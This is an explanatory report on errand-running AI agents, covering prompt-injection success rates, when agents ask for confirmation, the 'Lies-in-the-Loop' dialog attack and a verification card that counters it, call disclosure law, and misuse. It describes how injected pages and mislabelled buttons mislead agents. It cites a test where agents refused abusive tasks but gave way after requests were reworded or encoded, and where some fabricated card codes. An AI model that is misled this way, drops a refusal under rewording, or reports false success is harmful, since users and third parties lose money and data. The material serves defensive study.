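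The models released in September seem somewhat better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls it "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol" and less likely to make unauthorised transactions, but doesn't give a rate. OpenAI did report a figure for GPT-6 Sol in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives its score against instructions hidden in outside content as 97.13%, meaning 2.87% of attacks succeeded.

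That 2.87% can't be compared with the 3.70% for Opus 5 because the developers used different tests. In one comparison Anthropic ran on a shared set of attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Anthropic has an interest in that result, although it helped build the test with outside partners, including the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies. Some developers have published much less. VentureBeat compared four developers in June and found no injection rates from Google for its Gemini 3 models.

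### What a low rate means over millions of tasks

The number of users harmed depends on how many tasks agents perform, how often a task meets an attack, and how often the attack works:

successful attacks = tasks × share of tasks that meet an attack × success rate

Suppose agents carry out ten million errands and encounter an attack on one in 10,000, or 1,000 attacks in all. About 29 of those attacks succeed at a success rate of 2.87%, and about one at 0.08%. If attacks become a hundred times more common, those numbers rise to 2,870 and 80. The share of errands that encounter an attack is therefore as important as the success rate, but developers' tests don't measure it because they expose the agent to an attack every time.

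Opus 5 resisted all 1,290 attempts with its safeguards on, but that doesn't show the true success rate of attacks is zero. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.23%, which would mean about 230 successes in 100,000 attacks. The uncertainty is larger than this because the attempts came from only 129 scenarios.

Attackers can also try more than once. In the shared test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. At least one of fifteen attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with about 38% if the attempts had been independent. As with an agent's own retries, attempts that fail for the same reason tend to keep failing. The test may still overstate the models' resistance, because it uses a fixed collection of known methods and attackers can invent new ones. However, a real attacker usually knows less about the product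 than Anthropic's testers did, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

OpenAI has said that some attacks on AI browsers will probably persist, according to Fortune (2025). If so, it will remain important to limit what a misled agent can do. An agent that can only read public pages might return a bad summary, but one that can also open the user's inbox and send messages could reveal her private emails.

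### Whether a voice can do the same

A voice agent has the same weakness, because the other person's words reach the model that decides what to do next. The agent can't ignore those words. If a restaurant host offers 7:30 instead of 7:00, the agent should consider it. But if the host asks for the user's home address or tells the agent to cancel another booking, the agent should check whether the user has authorised that.

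There is little direct evidence about injection through phone calls. In VentureBeat's comparison, the developers' injection tests covered tool use, coding, computer use, browsers and connections to other apps, but not phone calls. The closest result comes from the restaurant test described earlier. Nobody was trying to trick the voice agent in that test, but it still acted as a confused deputy when it used Avery's permission to answer Cameron's question.

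A phone call gives an attacker fewer opportunities than a web page. The user or her agent usually chooses the number, and a person can speak to only one agent at a time, though a recorded menu could reach many. Limits such as Gemini's approved call plan should help even when the call completely misleads the agent, if software outside the model enforces them. The risk grows if the agent can use the user's email or accounts during the call, or later treats something in the transcript as an instruction.

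## When an agent should ask before it acts

Asking for confirmation gives the user a last chance to stop an agent that has misread a page or followed instructions on a malicious one. It also interrupts her, and she probably used an agent so she wouldn't have to think about the errand. How often the agent should ask depends on what could go wrong and on whether she would notice.

### From every click to none

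Most products ask the user to approve a plan, a single action or everything within a standing limit. Asking about every click can take longer than doing the task by hand. In the test of real purchases and bookings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser actions on the tasks it completed. A user who spent five seconds checking each one would need more than five minutes, while a person typically did a whole task by hand in about four and a half. An agent that never asks avoids this delay, but it may buy the wrong flight.

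An agent can show the user its planned steps and ask for approval before it starts. Gemini Agent, an experimental Google feature, lists the proposed tasks and lets the user confirm or decline each one, or tap "Confirm all". Approving the plan in advance reduces interruptions, but the agent writes the plan before it knows what it will find. A user might approve "book a hotel near the conference for under $200" and learn afterwards that the only room left was non-refundable.

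An agent should ask the user to approve a single action once it knows the price and terms, but before it acts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a checkpoint is useless as consent if it appears after the payment or message has gone. Under a stricter rule, the user performs the last step herself. When Gemini operates Android apps, it can fill a basket, but Google leaves it to the user to place the order or confirm the ride.

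A standing limit approves a whole class of actions in advance, such as any grocery order under $120 from one shop. AP2's spending caps work this way. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a Muse user can restrict a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, and can give the agent read-only access to a service. With a standing limit, the user doesn't have to approve each action, but she has to foresee what could go wrong. For example, a $120 cap won't stop an agent from ordering $110 of the wrong food.

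One errand can need several permissions. In Muse, a shopping task involves separate permissions for connecting a retailer, letting the agent read an inbox and authorising a purchase (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026). A user who has connected a clothes shop hasn't agreed to buy a coat there months later.

### Which actions are consequential

Each of the five parts of the definition of a consequential action can serve as a test, and the table applies them all to six errands. Shi and DiFranzo would direct human attention to much the same actions, and also to moments when the agent is very uncertain. The last column is a judgement about what would be reasonable, assuming the user has asked for the errand and the agent has no special reason for doubt.

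| Action | Money | Can the user undo it? | Data disclosed | Commitment | Others affected | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a refundable hotel room | None yet | Yes, until the deadline | Name, card | Slight | Hardly anyone | The plan |
| Buy a non-refundable fare | $400 | No | Name, date of birth | Firm | Fellow travellers | The purchase |
| Submit a medical form | None | No | Health history | Slight | Relatives it mentions | The answers, before submission |
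| Cancel a broadband contract by phone | Perhaps a fee | Seldom on the old terms | Account details | Firm | The household | The call, with limits |
| Repeat the weekly groceries | $90 | Partly | Little that is new | Slight | The household | A standing limit |
| Move a dinner with four friends | None | Only with another message | The user's plans | Social | The four friends | The message |

An agent that asks for approval only above a certain price would submit a medical form or message the user's friends without asking. Submitting the form is free, but a correction sent later doesn't remove the first version from the clinic's files. The form may also contain other people's information, such as a parent's illness. The agent should show the user the answers before submitting them, because "Submit the form?" gives the user nothing to check.

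The hotel room is refundable only until a certain hour. An agent that books it under an approved plan should tell the user when free cancellation ends, while she still has time to cancel. If she asks for a room for tonight and the deadline has already passed, the booking is nonrefundable, like the fare, and needs the same approval.

Cancelling a contract can be harder to reverse than making a purchase, because the company may no longer offer the old price. If the contract is for home internet, everyone else in the house loses the connection too. Small details can also change whether an agent should ask. If the supermarket replaces a cereal with one that contains nuts, the agent should check with a household that has a nut allergy, even if the order is still under the spending limit.

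### What a question is worth

A simple rule compares the losses that a question prevents with the cost of asking it:

ask if p × L × c > k

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, c is the share of errors the user would catch when asked, and k is the loss from interrupting the user. The figures below are assumed for illustration.

Suppose an agent is about to buy a $400 fare and there is a 3% chance it has made a mistake. If the user would catch 70% of such mistakes, asking her first is worth 0.03 × $400 × 0.7, or $8.40. If she habitually taps "Approve" and catches only 10%, asking is worth $1.20. Suppose the interruption costs $2, counting her time and the chance that the fare rises before she answers. Asking is then worthwhile only if she catches more than about 17% of mistakes, so the agent should ask in the first case but not the second.

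A confirmation gives very little protection to people who don't read it, so an agent buying tickets for them needs another safeguard, such as a clearer prompt, a spending limit or a fare they can cancel.

Asking fewer questions can also protect a user better, because people check less carefully when they are asked often. For example, an agent might make 20 purchases in a week, three for $400 and 17 for $10, each with a 3% chance of error. If it asks about all 20 and the user, worn down, catches 20% of the errors, the questions prevent $8.22 of expected losses and cost $40 in interruptions, at $2 each. If it asks about only the three large purchases and she catches 70% of the errors in them, the questions prevent $25.20 of expected losses and cost $6.

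An agent should estimate the chance of error separately for each decision. If it can't tell whether "next Friday" means this week or the week after, it might have a 30% chance of choosing wrongly, which makes asking about the same fare worth $84. Estimating this chance is difficult because agents often show no doubt when they are wrong, as in their false reports of success. The loss should also include losses to other people. Otherwise, the rule will count a cancelled dinner with four friends as no loss.

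The rule also assumes that the user has already decided to do the thing and only wants to avoid a mistake. If she asked the agent to look at flights, it has no authority to buy one, even if it is certain to pick the one she would have chosen. It also has no authority to disclose her illness without her permission. These decisions are hers, so the agent should ask even when it is unlikely to make a mistake.

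### What the companies require

Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, written for the agent now called Tasks, says Gemini should ask before sending communications, changing the user's data, making purchases or submitting web forms. Gemini also asks before starting any task that involves browsing, so one purchase can bring at least two prompts.

Some confirmation rules cover actions that affect other people. For example, users must review and confirm planned edits to shared documents. In Android apps, where the user already makes the final click on an order, Google also has Gemini ask before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address. Users can choose "Always allow" or "Ask every time", but this setting controls whether Gemini may operate other apps, not whether it may buy something in them.

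According to GeekRadar, Meta requires Muse to get separate approval for each purchase, even when the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* says Muse also asks before it sends an email. A second agent, Sentinel, also helps decide when to ask. It runs separately on the same cloud computer and can allow an action, block it or send it to the user. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that nothing Muse does will reach the internet without Sentinel's approval.

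OpenAI requires a security check for every purchase through ChatGPT Wallet. When Anthropic began testing Claude in Chrome in August 2025, it said the agent would ask before high-risk actions such as publishing content, making a purchase or sharing personal data.

All four companies want the agent to get the user's approval before a purchase. Google's list is the broadest in one respect, because "submitting web forms" covers the medical form as well as the checkout. It also covers newsletter sign-ups, so a user may see the same kind of prompt for a newsletter as for a medical form.

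These policies describe what the agents are supposed to do. Google says only that Gemini "is designed to" or "aims to" ask, and warns that it might complete a purchase without permission or ask the user to do a step it could normally do itself. Google's help pages give no rate for either error, and a user would need both rates to know whether the policy works.

Some evidence comes from experiments outside the products. In Li's simulation, the strongest models usually consulted the operator when they couldn't check an earlier request, but they had an obvious reason for doubt. Hossen's undefended agents had no such warning, and the misleading notes worked on them every time. A model misled by a page can't be relied on to ask, which is a good argument for having separate software decide when to ask, as Meta does. But Sentinel is itself an AI agent, so separation reduces the problem but doesn't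 remove it.

Outsiders can rarely find out where an agent's checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and found a clear account of the checkpoints in only 6. Forty clearly showed how the system controlled the agent's tools, and 37 showed how it kept records of what the agent did. The researchers chose documents with unusually detailed technical information, so ordinary product pages may well be vaguer. Their count covers only what developers publish, so some developers may have checkpoints that they don't describe.

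### How carefully people read the prompts

People using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to the consumer-technology site Techlicious. Anthropic says that such a rate leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

People who approve 93% of prompts may still have read them all. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 proposed actions are wrong and users refuse 70. Those refusals could include all 30 errors, plus 40 correct actions that users had changed their minds about, or they could include no errors. Refusing 7% of prompts at random would catch about two of the errors. The approval rate is 93% in all three cases, so it is almost no help in estimating c, the number that matters in the rule.

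Researchers could measure c by putting known errors in a series of prompts and counting how many people refuse. They could also time the responses, since someone who responds to a list of flight conditions in half a second hasn't read it. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) proposes a study of this kind, with real people, as future work. Until someone runs one on shopping and booking agents, the 70% and 10% in the example remain guesses.

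The way programmers respond to Claude Code's approval prompts may also be a poor guide to how people will respond when an agent runs errands for them. A programmer can face dozens of prompts in an afternoon, many for harmless commands, and can inspect the finished code later. Someone buying a flight sees fewer prompts, understands them better and cares about the money, so she will probably read them more carefully at first. It is much less certain that she will still do so after a year of correct bookings.

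Irshad and colleagues draw on older research showing that security warnings fail when people are used to them or don't understand them, and work better when they are clear, specific and accurate. Shi and DiFranzo cite a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that people may accept an AI's recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it. The same research suggests that interrupting people helps only if it makes them think rather than click out of habit.

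As agents become more accurate, users have less reason to read approval prompts carefully. With a 3% error rate, about one prompt in 33 describes a mistake. If a new model cuts the rate to 0.3%, a user will see more than 300 correct actions for every wrong one, so it makes sense for her to skim. If she then catches only 10% of errors, asking her before buying a $400 fare would save an average of 12 cents, assuming an error wastes the whole fare.

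### The case for asking less

Meta's executives have made this argument themselves, telling Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve reflexively, which can undermine safety. Meta hopes to take a cut of Muse's transactions, so it would benefit if fewer users stopped to reconsider a purchase. But the argument is still sound. The twenty-purchase week shows that extra prompts can leave a user less protected as well as annoyed.

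Waiting for an answer also has drawbacks. A restaurant may give away the table while the user is in a meeting. An agent running an errand overnight can't ask the user anything until morning. Each prompt may cost far more than the $2 in the example for a user who finds it hard to type or read a screen, and that user may have the most to gain from an agent.

Prompts can also shift work and blame onto the wrong person. Shi and DiFranzo argue that showing users what an agent did can become a substitute for accountability if users are left to check it when it is too late to intervene. A confirmation prompt that nobody could reasonably assess has a similar effect, because the provider can cite the user's approval even if the prompt described a 40-step errand in one line.

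An agent can often protect the user without stopping to ask each time. It can make its actions easy to undo, as Google does with a link that reverses Gemini's changes in apps such as Gmail and Calendar. It can also hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, choose a refundable rate when it costs little more, or save minor questions and ask them together. It can ask only when something differs from the request, such as a later arrival or a new fee.

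Fixed spending thresholds work best against honest mistakes, because an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. If an agent never asks about purchases under $50, a malicious page can try to get it to spend $49. A limit on total spending would contain the damage, as would asking before the agent pays a business for the first time.

The argument for acting without asking is also much weaker when the user can't undo the action. Google advises against scheduling tasks that involve sensitive information or actions, partly because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake. Meta still requires the user to approve every purchase, despite its executives' concern. Muse's average purchase is above $200, so at the same 3% error rate and 70% catch rate, each of those prompts would be worth more than $4.

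### What a confirmation must show

Suppose a user asks her agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labelled "Save draft", but clicking it sends 5,000 to a stranger's account. If the agent's confirmation dialog copies the button's label, she will see a request to save a draft and approve it, however carefully she reads. Security researchers call this kind of attack "Lies-in-the-Loop". An attacker can also pad the dialog with harmless text until the dangerous part is out of view, or get the model to write a misleading summary.

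The Verifiable Action Card, which Irshad and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is a dialog that doesn't depend on the page's labels or the model's description. It works as follows:

1. When the agent is about to submit or send something, ordinary software reads the form behind the button, including its hidden fields. It notes where the data will go, the recipient, the amount and any attached file.
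2. The software compares these with the user's original request. It raises a warning if she never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if she asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something.
3. A card with the real details appears in the browser's own interface, where the page can't restyle or hide it. "Deny" is the most prominent button. If everything matches the request, the user gets a lighter prompt that needs one tap.
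4. If she approves, the software records the recipient and the amount. It checks them again in the outgoing request and cancels the action if either has changed.

For the supposed draft, the card shows a transfer of 5,000 to an address the user has never named.

The researchers built 24 test pages, 13 with attacks and 11 with legitimate tasks. On one attack page, a button marked "Pay $20" submitted a payment of 2,000. Another showed the right payee during approval and replaced it on submission. The researchers did 293 runs in total, using agents based on several models, mostly older ones.

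| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Prompts per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% | 0 |
| Dialog based on the page's label | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |

The conditions in the second and third rows both asked a person before acting, and did so about equally often, yet the ordinary dialog stopped almost nothing. A prompt can therefore satisfy a policy that requires human approval while providing hardly any protection.

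The 0% calls for more caution because a program played the user. In the ordinary condition, the program refused only when the label contained something alarming that the task didn't call for, such as "Delete". With the card, it refused every action that carried the warning. The result shows that the software flagged every attack that reached a prompt, but not that a tired user would refuse. A user who approves everything would approve the transfer even with the card.

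The warning may also appear too often in ordinary use. In the legitimate test tasks, the user had named any outside recipient and any amount, which real users often can't do. Someone who asks for "the cheapest flight to Lisbon in March" doesn't know the price, so under the published rule the card would flag a good $400 fare as risky, and the simulated user would have refused it. People who see that warning on most of their purchases will learn to ignore it. Comparing the price with a range the user has given, such as "under $450", would help.

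The card's fields suit a bank transfer better than an errand. They don't include the travel date, the items in a basket or the refund terms, so a pre-ticked warranty would show up only as a slightly higher total. For the flight, a useful confirmation might read: "Pay $412 to the airline for one adult, Chicago to Lisbon, Friday 12 March at 17:40. No refunds. You asked for 'around the 12th, under $450'." Quoting her request lets her compare it with the result without relying on memory. Since the refund terms come from the airline's page, the prompt should attribute them to the airline and link to the page.

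Some systems already send approval requests directly to the user without passing them through the model. Meta has said that Muse does this, and AP2's trusted screen does much the same for payments. This prevents a misled model from rewording the request, but the details in the request still have to come from the action the agent will actually take.

### Approving a phone call

A phone call has no single final step at which an agent can stop and ask for approval. The other person can change the terms at any point, and the agent may have to accept or refuse within a few seconds. Companies therefore ask users for most of their approval before the call. On the Pixel 11, Gemini shows the user its plan, and she has to tap "Call for me" before it calls (Blake, 2026, *Gemini Can Now Make Phone Calls for You, Canada Has to Wait*). For appointment calls that start in Search or Maps, Google confirms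 details such as the preferred time and party size before it phones.

When a user approves a call, they approve a brief, and its usefulness depends on the limits it sets. Suppose Omar wants to cancel his broadband. He tells the agent to accept a fee of up to $30, to take the first free date if the fee is higher, and to refuse any new contract. The representative says that cancelling today costs $90, that it is free from 3 January, and that Omar could have $15 off each month if he stays for another year. The brief covers all of this, so the agent declines the discount and requests 3 January without checking with Omar again.

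Then the representative mentions that the landline number will stop working too. Omar didn't think of that, and his father calls that number every Sunday.

During the call, the agent can ask the representative to wait and send Omar a short question: "Cancelling also ends your landline number. Go ahead?" Omar is the right person to decide, but he has perhaps half a minute while the representative waits. He is more likely to agree without thinking than he would be at his desk, and he may not see the message at all. If briefs cover what comes up in 80 of 100 calls, and users answer in time in half of the rest, ten calls still end without a decision. These figures are also illustrative.

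A user who is following the call has more control, because she can take over and speak for herself. This suits a call that might turn into a negotiation, but she saves little time if she listens throughout. Gemini hangs up when the business asks for something outside the plan. This protects a user who isn't following the call, but hanging up to ask her a question after 40 minutes on hold wastes that wait.

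The agent could instead make a provisional arrangement. Many restaurants and hotels let customers cancel a booking for free, so an agent that can't reach its user can book the table and ask her afterwards. It has to tell her when free cancellation ends, and it should cancel by then if she hasn't answered, unless she agreed to something else beforehand. Meanwhile the restaurant is keeping a table for someone who may not want it, and if the agent books three restaurants, all three have to keep tables while she decides.

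A provisional cancellation doesn't work well for Omar's broadband, because some companies would put a note on the account and wait for him to confirm, while others would process the cancellation at once. If the representative can't leave the request open and Omar doesn't answer, the agent should end the call without cancelling, since paying for another month of broadband is better for him than losing the number.

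A brief is therefore enough for terms the user can predict, such as times and prices. If something unexpected comes up, the agent should ask the user during the call. As a fallback, it can make a provisional booking if the business offers one and cancelling is free. In each case, the agent needs to compare what it is about to accept with what the user approved, much as the Verifiable Action Card checks the outgoing request. On the phone, it should do this when the representative reads the terms back. If Omar has agreed to lose the landline on 3 January and the representative reads back 3 December, the agent doesn't have his approval for that date and shouldn't say yes.

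## What a calling agent owes the people it calls

A representative who reads contract terms back to an AI agent didn't choose to deal with one. She does part of the work, while the user gets an errand done and the provider gets a customer. At the least, she needs to know that she is talking to an AI and how to stop such calls.

### Disclosure at the start of a call

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex phoning businesses in a voice that said "um". According to Fortune, the system recorded the conversations and didn't identify itself to the hosts and receptionists who answered. After this raised privacy questions, Google said that Duplex would identify itself at the start of each call. In the original announcement, Google Research had called transparency "a key part" of the service but promised only to make the purpose of a call clear, which a caller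 can do without revealing that it is a machine.

Gemini now tells businesses more at the start of a call. Blake reports from Google's support document that, in the Pixel 11 test, it says it is an AI assistant calling for someone, gives the user's name and mentions that it is recording. If the user takes over, Gemini announces that before leaving the call. Muse's opening is less well documented. The insurance staff who hung up on it evidently knew that it was an AI, but the Meta employee's complaint about them doesn't show when they found out or what Muse told them.

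A host who knows from the start that the caller is an AI agent can spell out a street name, avoid murmuring "mm-hmm" while she types, and insist on a full read-back before she writes anything down. She can also choose what to say on a recorded line. If she finds out only afterwards, it is too late to do any of this, and she can't ask for the calls to stop until she knows she is getting them.

If AI callers routinely pass for people, hosts will start to suspect that human callers with an even voice or an odd rhythm are AIs. That would be hardest on people who already struggle to be understood by phone, such as those who stammer or speak through a synthesiser.

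### Whether people hang up

The main argument against early disclosure is that some people will hang up. Some businesses hung up on Muse, and TechSpot notes that it is unclear how businesses will respond to Gemini. The reports on Muse don't give a hang-up rate. The rate also can't be determined from the gap between human callers and the AI in the Meta tests that KSL reported, because that gap includes the AI's mistakes as well as hang-ups.

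Insurers are also unusual because they have to check that a caller is allowed to discuss a policy, so a stranger calling for a policyholder is a problem for them whether or not the stranger is human. A restaurant with empty tables has much less reason to hang up on an AI agent.

Suppose an agent gets the booking in 80% of calls where the host stays on the line. If one host in ten hangs up at the disclosure, the success rate falls to 72%. If four in ten do, it falls to 48%, and the provider has a strong incentive to delay the disclosure until the host has already looked up the table. Delaying it would probably raise the success rate, but only by withholding a fact that would have led some hosts to hang up. The user should bear the consequences of a host's refusal, since she can make the call herself.

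An agent may prevent some hang-ups, while still disclosing that it is an AI, by giving its reason for calling right away. If it says "I'm an automated assistant" and then pauses, it sounds like a sales robocall. It could instead say, "Hello, I'm an AI assistant calling for Dana Alvarez, who'd like a table for five on Friday. This call is recorded." Google has used a similar introduction in its calls to check opening hours, stating the reason for the call and that it is automated. Providers could easily test whether this wording keeps more people on the line, since they have the call records.

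### American law on automated calls

American law on automated calls grew out of anger at unwanted sales calls, and it is a poor fit for calls that run errands. The main federal statute, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. That ruling now carries less weight in private lawsuits because the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act.

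Whether an agent needs consent to call depends on the kind of number it dials. Except in an emergency, an artificial-voice call to a mobile phone requires the prior consent of the person called, whatever the call is about. Home landlines have similar protection with more exceptions, and business landlines are generally not covered by the consent rules. Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

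The FCC's rules require written consent for an AI sales call to a consumer's mobile, the kind of call that has most worried Congress and the FCC. An agent that phones a restaurant's landline to book a table for a customer needs no consent under the Act. The law is less clear when an agent calls a self-employed plumber who takes bookings on her mobile. She advertises the number because she wants customers to call, but a lawyer could argue either way about whether that means she has agreed to calls from an artificial voice.

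Whether the user is buying or selling also matters. Someone who has an agent ask ten restaurants about a birthday dinner is a prospective customer, but a freelance web designer who has it ask the same restaurants whether they need a new site is making sales calls. Google doesn't allow Gemini to make telemarketing calls, so the designer couldn't use Gemini for these calls.

The FCC's rules also require an artificial-voice message to begin by identifying whoever is responsible for the call. A caller could meet this requirement without mentioning AI. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated calls. It also proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology to communicate by phone.

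State bot laws don't clearly require an AI agent to identify itself when it calls a business for a customer. Kumar and colleagues cite California's bot law as one that requires automated callers to identify themselves. But as enacted in 2018, it covers bots that communicate online, and it forbids using one to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote, so it doesn't obviously cover a phone call to a hair salon. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI with consumers to say so when a consumer clearly asks, but when Gemini calls a business, the customer is the one using the AI.

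US federal law lets one party to a call record it, but around a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent. If the person called hears that the agent is recording and keeps talking, that usually counts as consent. The agent therefore has to give notice before the conversation starts, and a provider that calls across the country has good reason to give it on every call.

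### The European rule

The European Union's rule is much more direct. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An exception covers cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, but it would hardly apply to an agent with a natural-sounding voice.

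Article 50 applies regardless of who is selling to whom or what kind of phone is called, so it protects a receptionist as much as a consumer. Gemini and Muse currently call only American businesses, but a company whose agent called restaurants in Lisbon or Berlin would need to begin its calls much as Gemini does.

### Why Gemini can't call five states

Google's calling is unavailable in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Rijo quotes the footnote that lists these states, and Google's help page for businesses has the same list. Neither source gives a reason.

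The closest thing to an explanation for the excluded states is from 2019, when a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company wanted to "carefully respect local/state laws" as it expanded, but didn't name the laws. Duplex covered 43 states at the time. The seven it left out were the five it still leaves out today, plus Kentucky and Texas.

Laws on automatic dialling machines are a more likely cause than recording rules, since Gemini can call businesses in California, which has some of the strictest recording rules. Indiana and Minnesota, for example, restrict devices that dial a number and play a "prerecorded or synthesized voice message" unless the person called has agreed or a live operator has asked first. A cautious lawyer might read that as covering Gemini. But this is a guess, because other states restrict such devices too, and Google calls businesses there.

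### How a business opts out

A business can opt out of Google's calls during one of them, and Google suggests saying something like "Please stop calling my business." The owner can also switch off "Bookings and enquiries from customers" in the settings of the business's Google profile. A separate switch covers calls in which Google checks details such as opening hours. Google also phones some businesses to map their phone menus, and a business has to leave a voicemail at another number to stop those calls. Even then, a Google employee may occasionally phone to confirm details.

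A spoken opt-out is quick, which helps someone with customers waiting. But it also lets an irritated temporary waiter end all such bookings for a restaurant whose owner may have wanted them. Google could reduce this risk by emailing the owner after each one and offering to reverse it.

An owner can change the settings before Google calls, but one who doesn't know about them will probably learn of the system only when the first call comes. An opt-in system would avoid that, but few small firms would hear of it, and those without online booking would lose the most. A bigger problem is that each company keeps its own list, so a restaurant that tells Google to stop can still get calls from Muse or Grok. A shared register, like the national Do Not Call list for consumers, would let the restaurant refuse calls from all of them at once.

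### What the calls cost a business

If a host earns $20 an hour, a three-minute booking call costs the restaurant $1 in wages. In 2019, The Verge found that OpenTable's cheapest online booking plan cost 25 cents per diner, or $1 for a table of four. A fuller plan cost $249 a month plus $1 per diner, and Resy charged up to $899 a month. At those 2019 prices, a phone call from an agent is no worse for the restaurant than an online booking, provided that the call leads to a booking and doesn't come while guests are waiting for the host.

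Many calls won't lead to a booking. When Gemini called two dealerships for one minivan, one of them spent staff time on a customer it didn't get. Suppose each dealership has a 60% chance of offering a suitable slot. If the agent calls the second only when the first has nothing, it makes 1.4 calls on average, because it needs the second 40% of the time. Calling both at once saves the user a few minutes, but the dealerships have to handle an average of 0.6 more calls per errand.

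Price comparisons can use much more of other people's time. Someone who phones dog groomers herself will probably give up after three or four because she is using her own time. With an agent, she might ask for ten quotes. If each call lasts three minutes, the calls take half an hour of the groomers' time, 27 minutes of it from the nine who don't get the job.

Whether a groomer should still answer depends on her chances. If n groomers get the same call and one of them wins the customer, answering is worthwhile on average when:

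v / n > w

Here v is the profit from the job and w is the cost of taking the call. With a profit of $25 and a cost of $1, answering pays as long as the agent calls fewer than 25 groomers. If only half of the users who ask for quotes buy, the limit falls to about 12. The groomer can't tell whether the agent is calling three groomers or thirty. Google limits how many times it calls a business for the same information, which helps with popular questions but doesn't limit how many businesses one user can ask.

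Calling agents could increase or reduce no-shows. People may feel less awkward about not turning up if they never spoke to the host. But an agent can phone to cancel as easily as it phoned to book, so users have less excuse for leaving a table empty. Providers could help by cancelling bookings that clash and restricting users who repeatedly fail to appear. If they don't, restaurants will probably ask more callers for deposits, and Gemini's users will lose out because Gemini can't pay deposits by phone.

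### More custom, and help for people who can't easily phone

The calls also bring business. Google has said that 60% of small businesses that rely on bookings had no online booking system, according to Digital Trends. The figure is from the Duplex years, and Google had a product to promote, but firms without such a system clearly lose customers who will only book online. Gemini is also most likely to phone these firms, since Faisal reports that it calls when a business has no website or form that can handle the request, and they pay Google nothing for the customers it brings.

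Some users gain far more from a calling agent than a few saved minutes. Without one, a deaf person, someone with a severe stammer or someone who finds phone calls frightening may have to ask a friend to call the dentist. Long before AI agents, the United States set up relay services, in which an operator speaks for a caller who types or signs. Federal disability rules require shops, restaurants and similar businesses to treat relay calls like any other calls.

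An ordinary AI agent isn't one of these relay services, so a business that hangs up on it probably doesn't break that rule, even if the user is deaf. Still, the possibility that the user can't use the phone is a good reason for a business to hesitate before refusing every AI caller. With the user's permission, an agent could mention that it is calling for someone who can't use the phone. Gemini might not be able to say this, because Google doesn't let it share health information on a call.

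### Deliberate abuse

Users can also misuse calling agents. Someone with a grudge against a salon could have an agent call it repeatedly, or fill its Saturdays with appointments nobody will keep. A reseller could use agents to book tables at popular restaurants and then sell the reservations. Since February 2025, New York State has barred third-party services from selling reservations without the restaurant's agreement, but the law doesn't stop one diner from holding five tables while she decides which to use.

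Fraudsters could also use these agents. The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI-generated voices followed calls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in the state's primary. The agency later fined the political consultant behind them $6 million. Those calls were recordings, and an agent that can answer questions could be more convincing. An agent that can open an account or enter a card number for its user in a browser could also open a hundred accounts or try a list of stolen cards.

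One safeguard is for the agent to refuse abusive requests. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) reports an October 2025 test of this. hCaptcha sells software that distinguishes people from bots. Its staff asked each of five agents to carry out about 20 kinds of abuse, including creating multiple accounts, testing card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. The agents were OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, and the computer-use tools from Anthropic and Google. The testers asked plainly at first, reworded the request if the agent refused, and finally tried simple tricks such as encoding the text.

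The agents completed 81 of the 89 attempts that hCaptcha counted. Only Comet held to a refusal, which it did twice. In 15 cases, an agent refused at first but complied after one or more further tries. When an agent failed, it was usually because it lacked a feature that the next version may have, so these failures offer little protection. Three of the five agents made up an expiry date and security code for a card, much as other agents have made up phone numbers on forms.

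hCaptcha has an interest in these results, and its report ends by recommending its own detection system. Its categories also overlap. It credits Anthropic's tool with completing all 18 of its cases while listing three missing features, so the totals are only approximate. Some of the tasks were ambiguous as well. Trying a run of coupon codes is a nuisance, but plenty of shoppers do it by hand. Even so, the testers also got agents to reset other people's passwords, which is hard to defend, and the pattern was similar across products from five companies.

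The test is more than a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones it used, so it can't show how often the agents of December 2026 would refuse. The prompt injection rates that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 can't show this either, because they measure whether an agent obeys instructions from a stranger rather than from its user.

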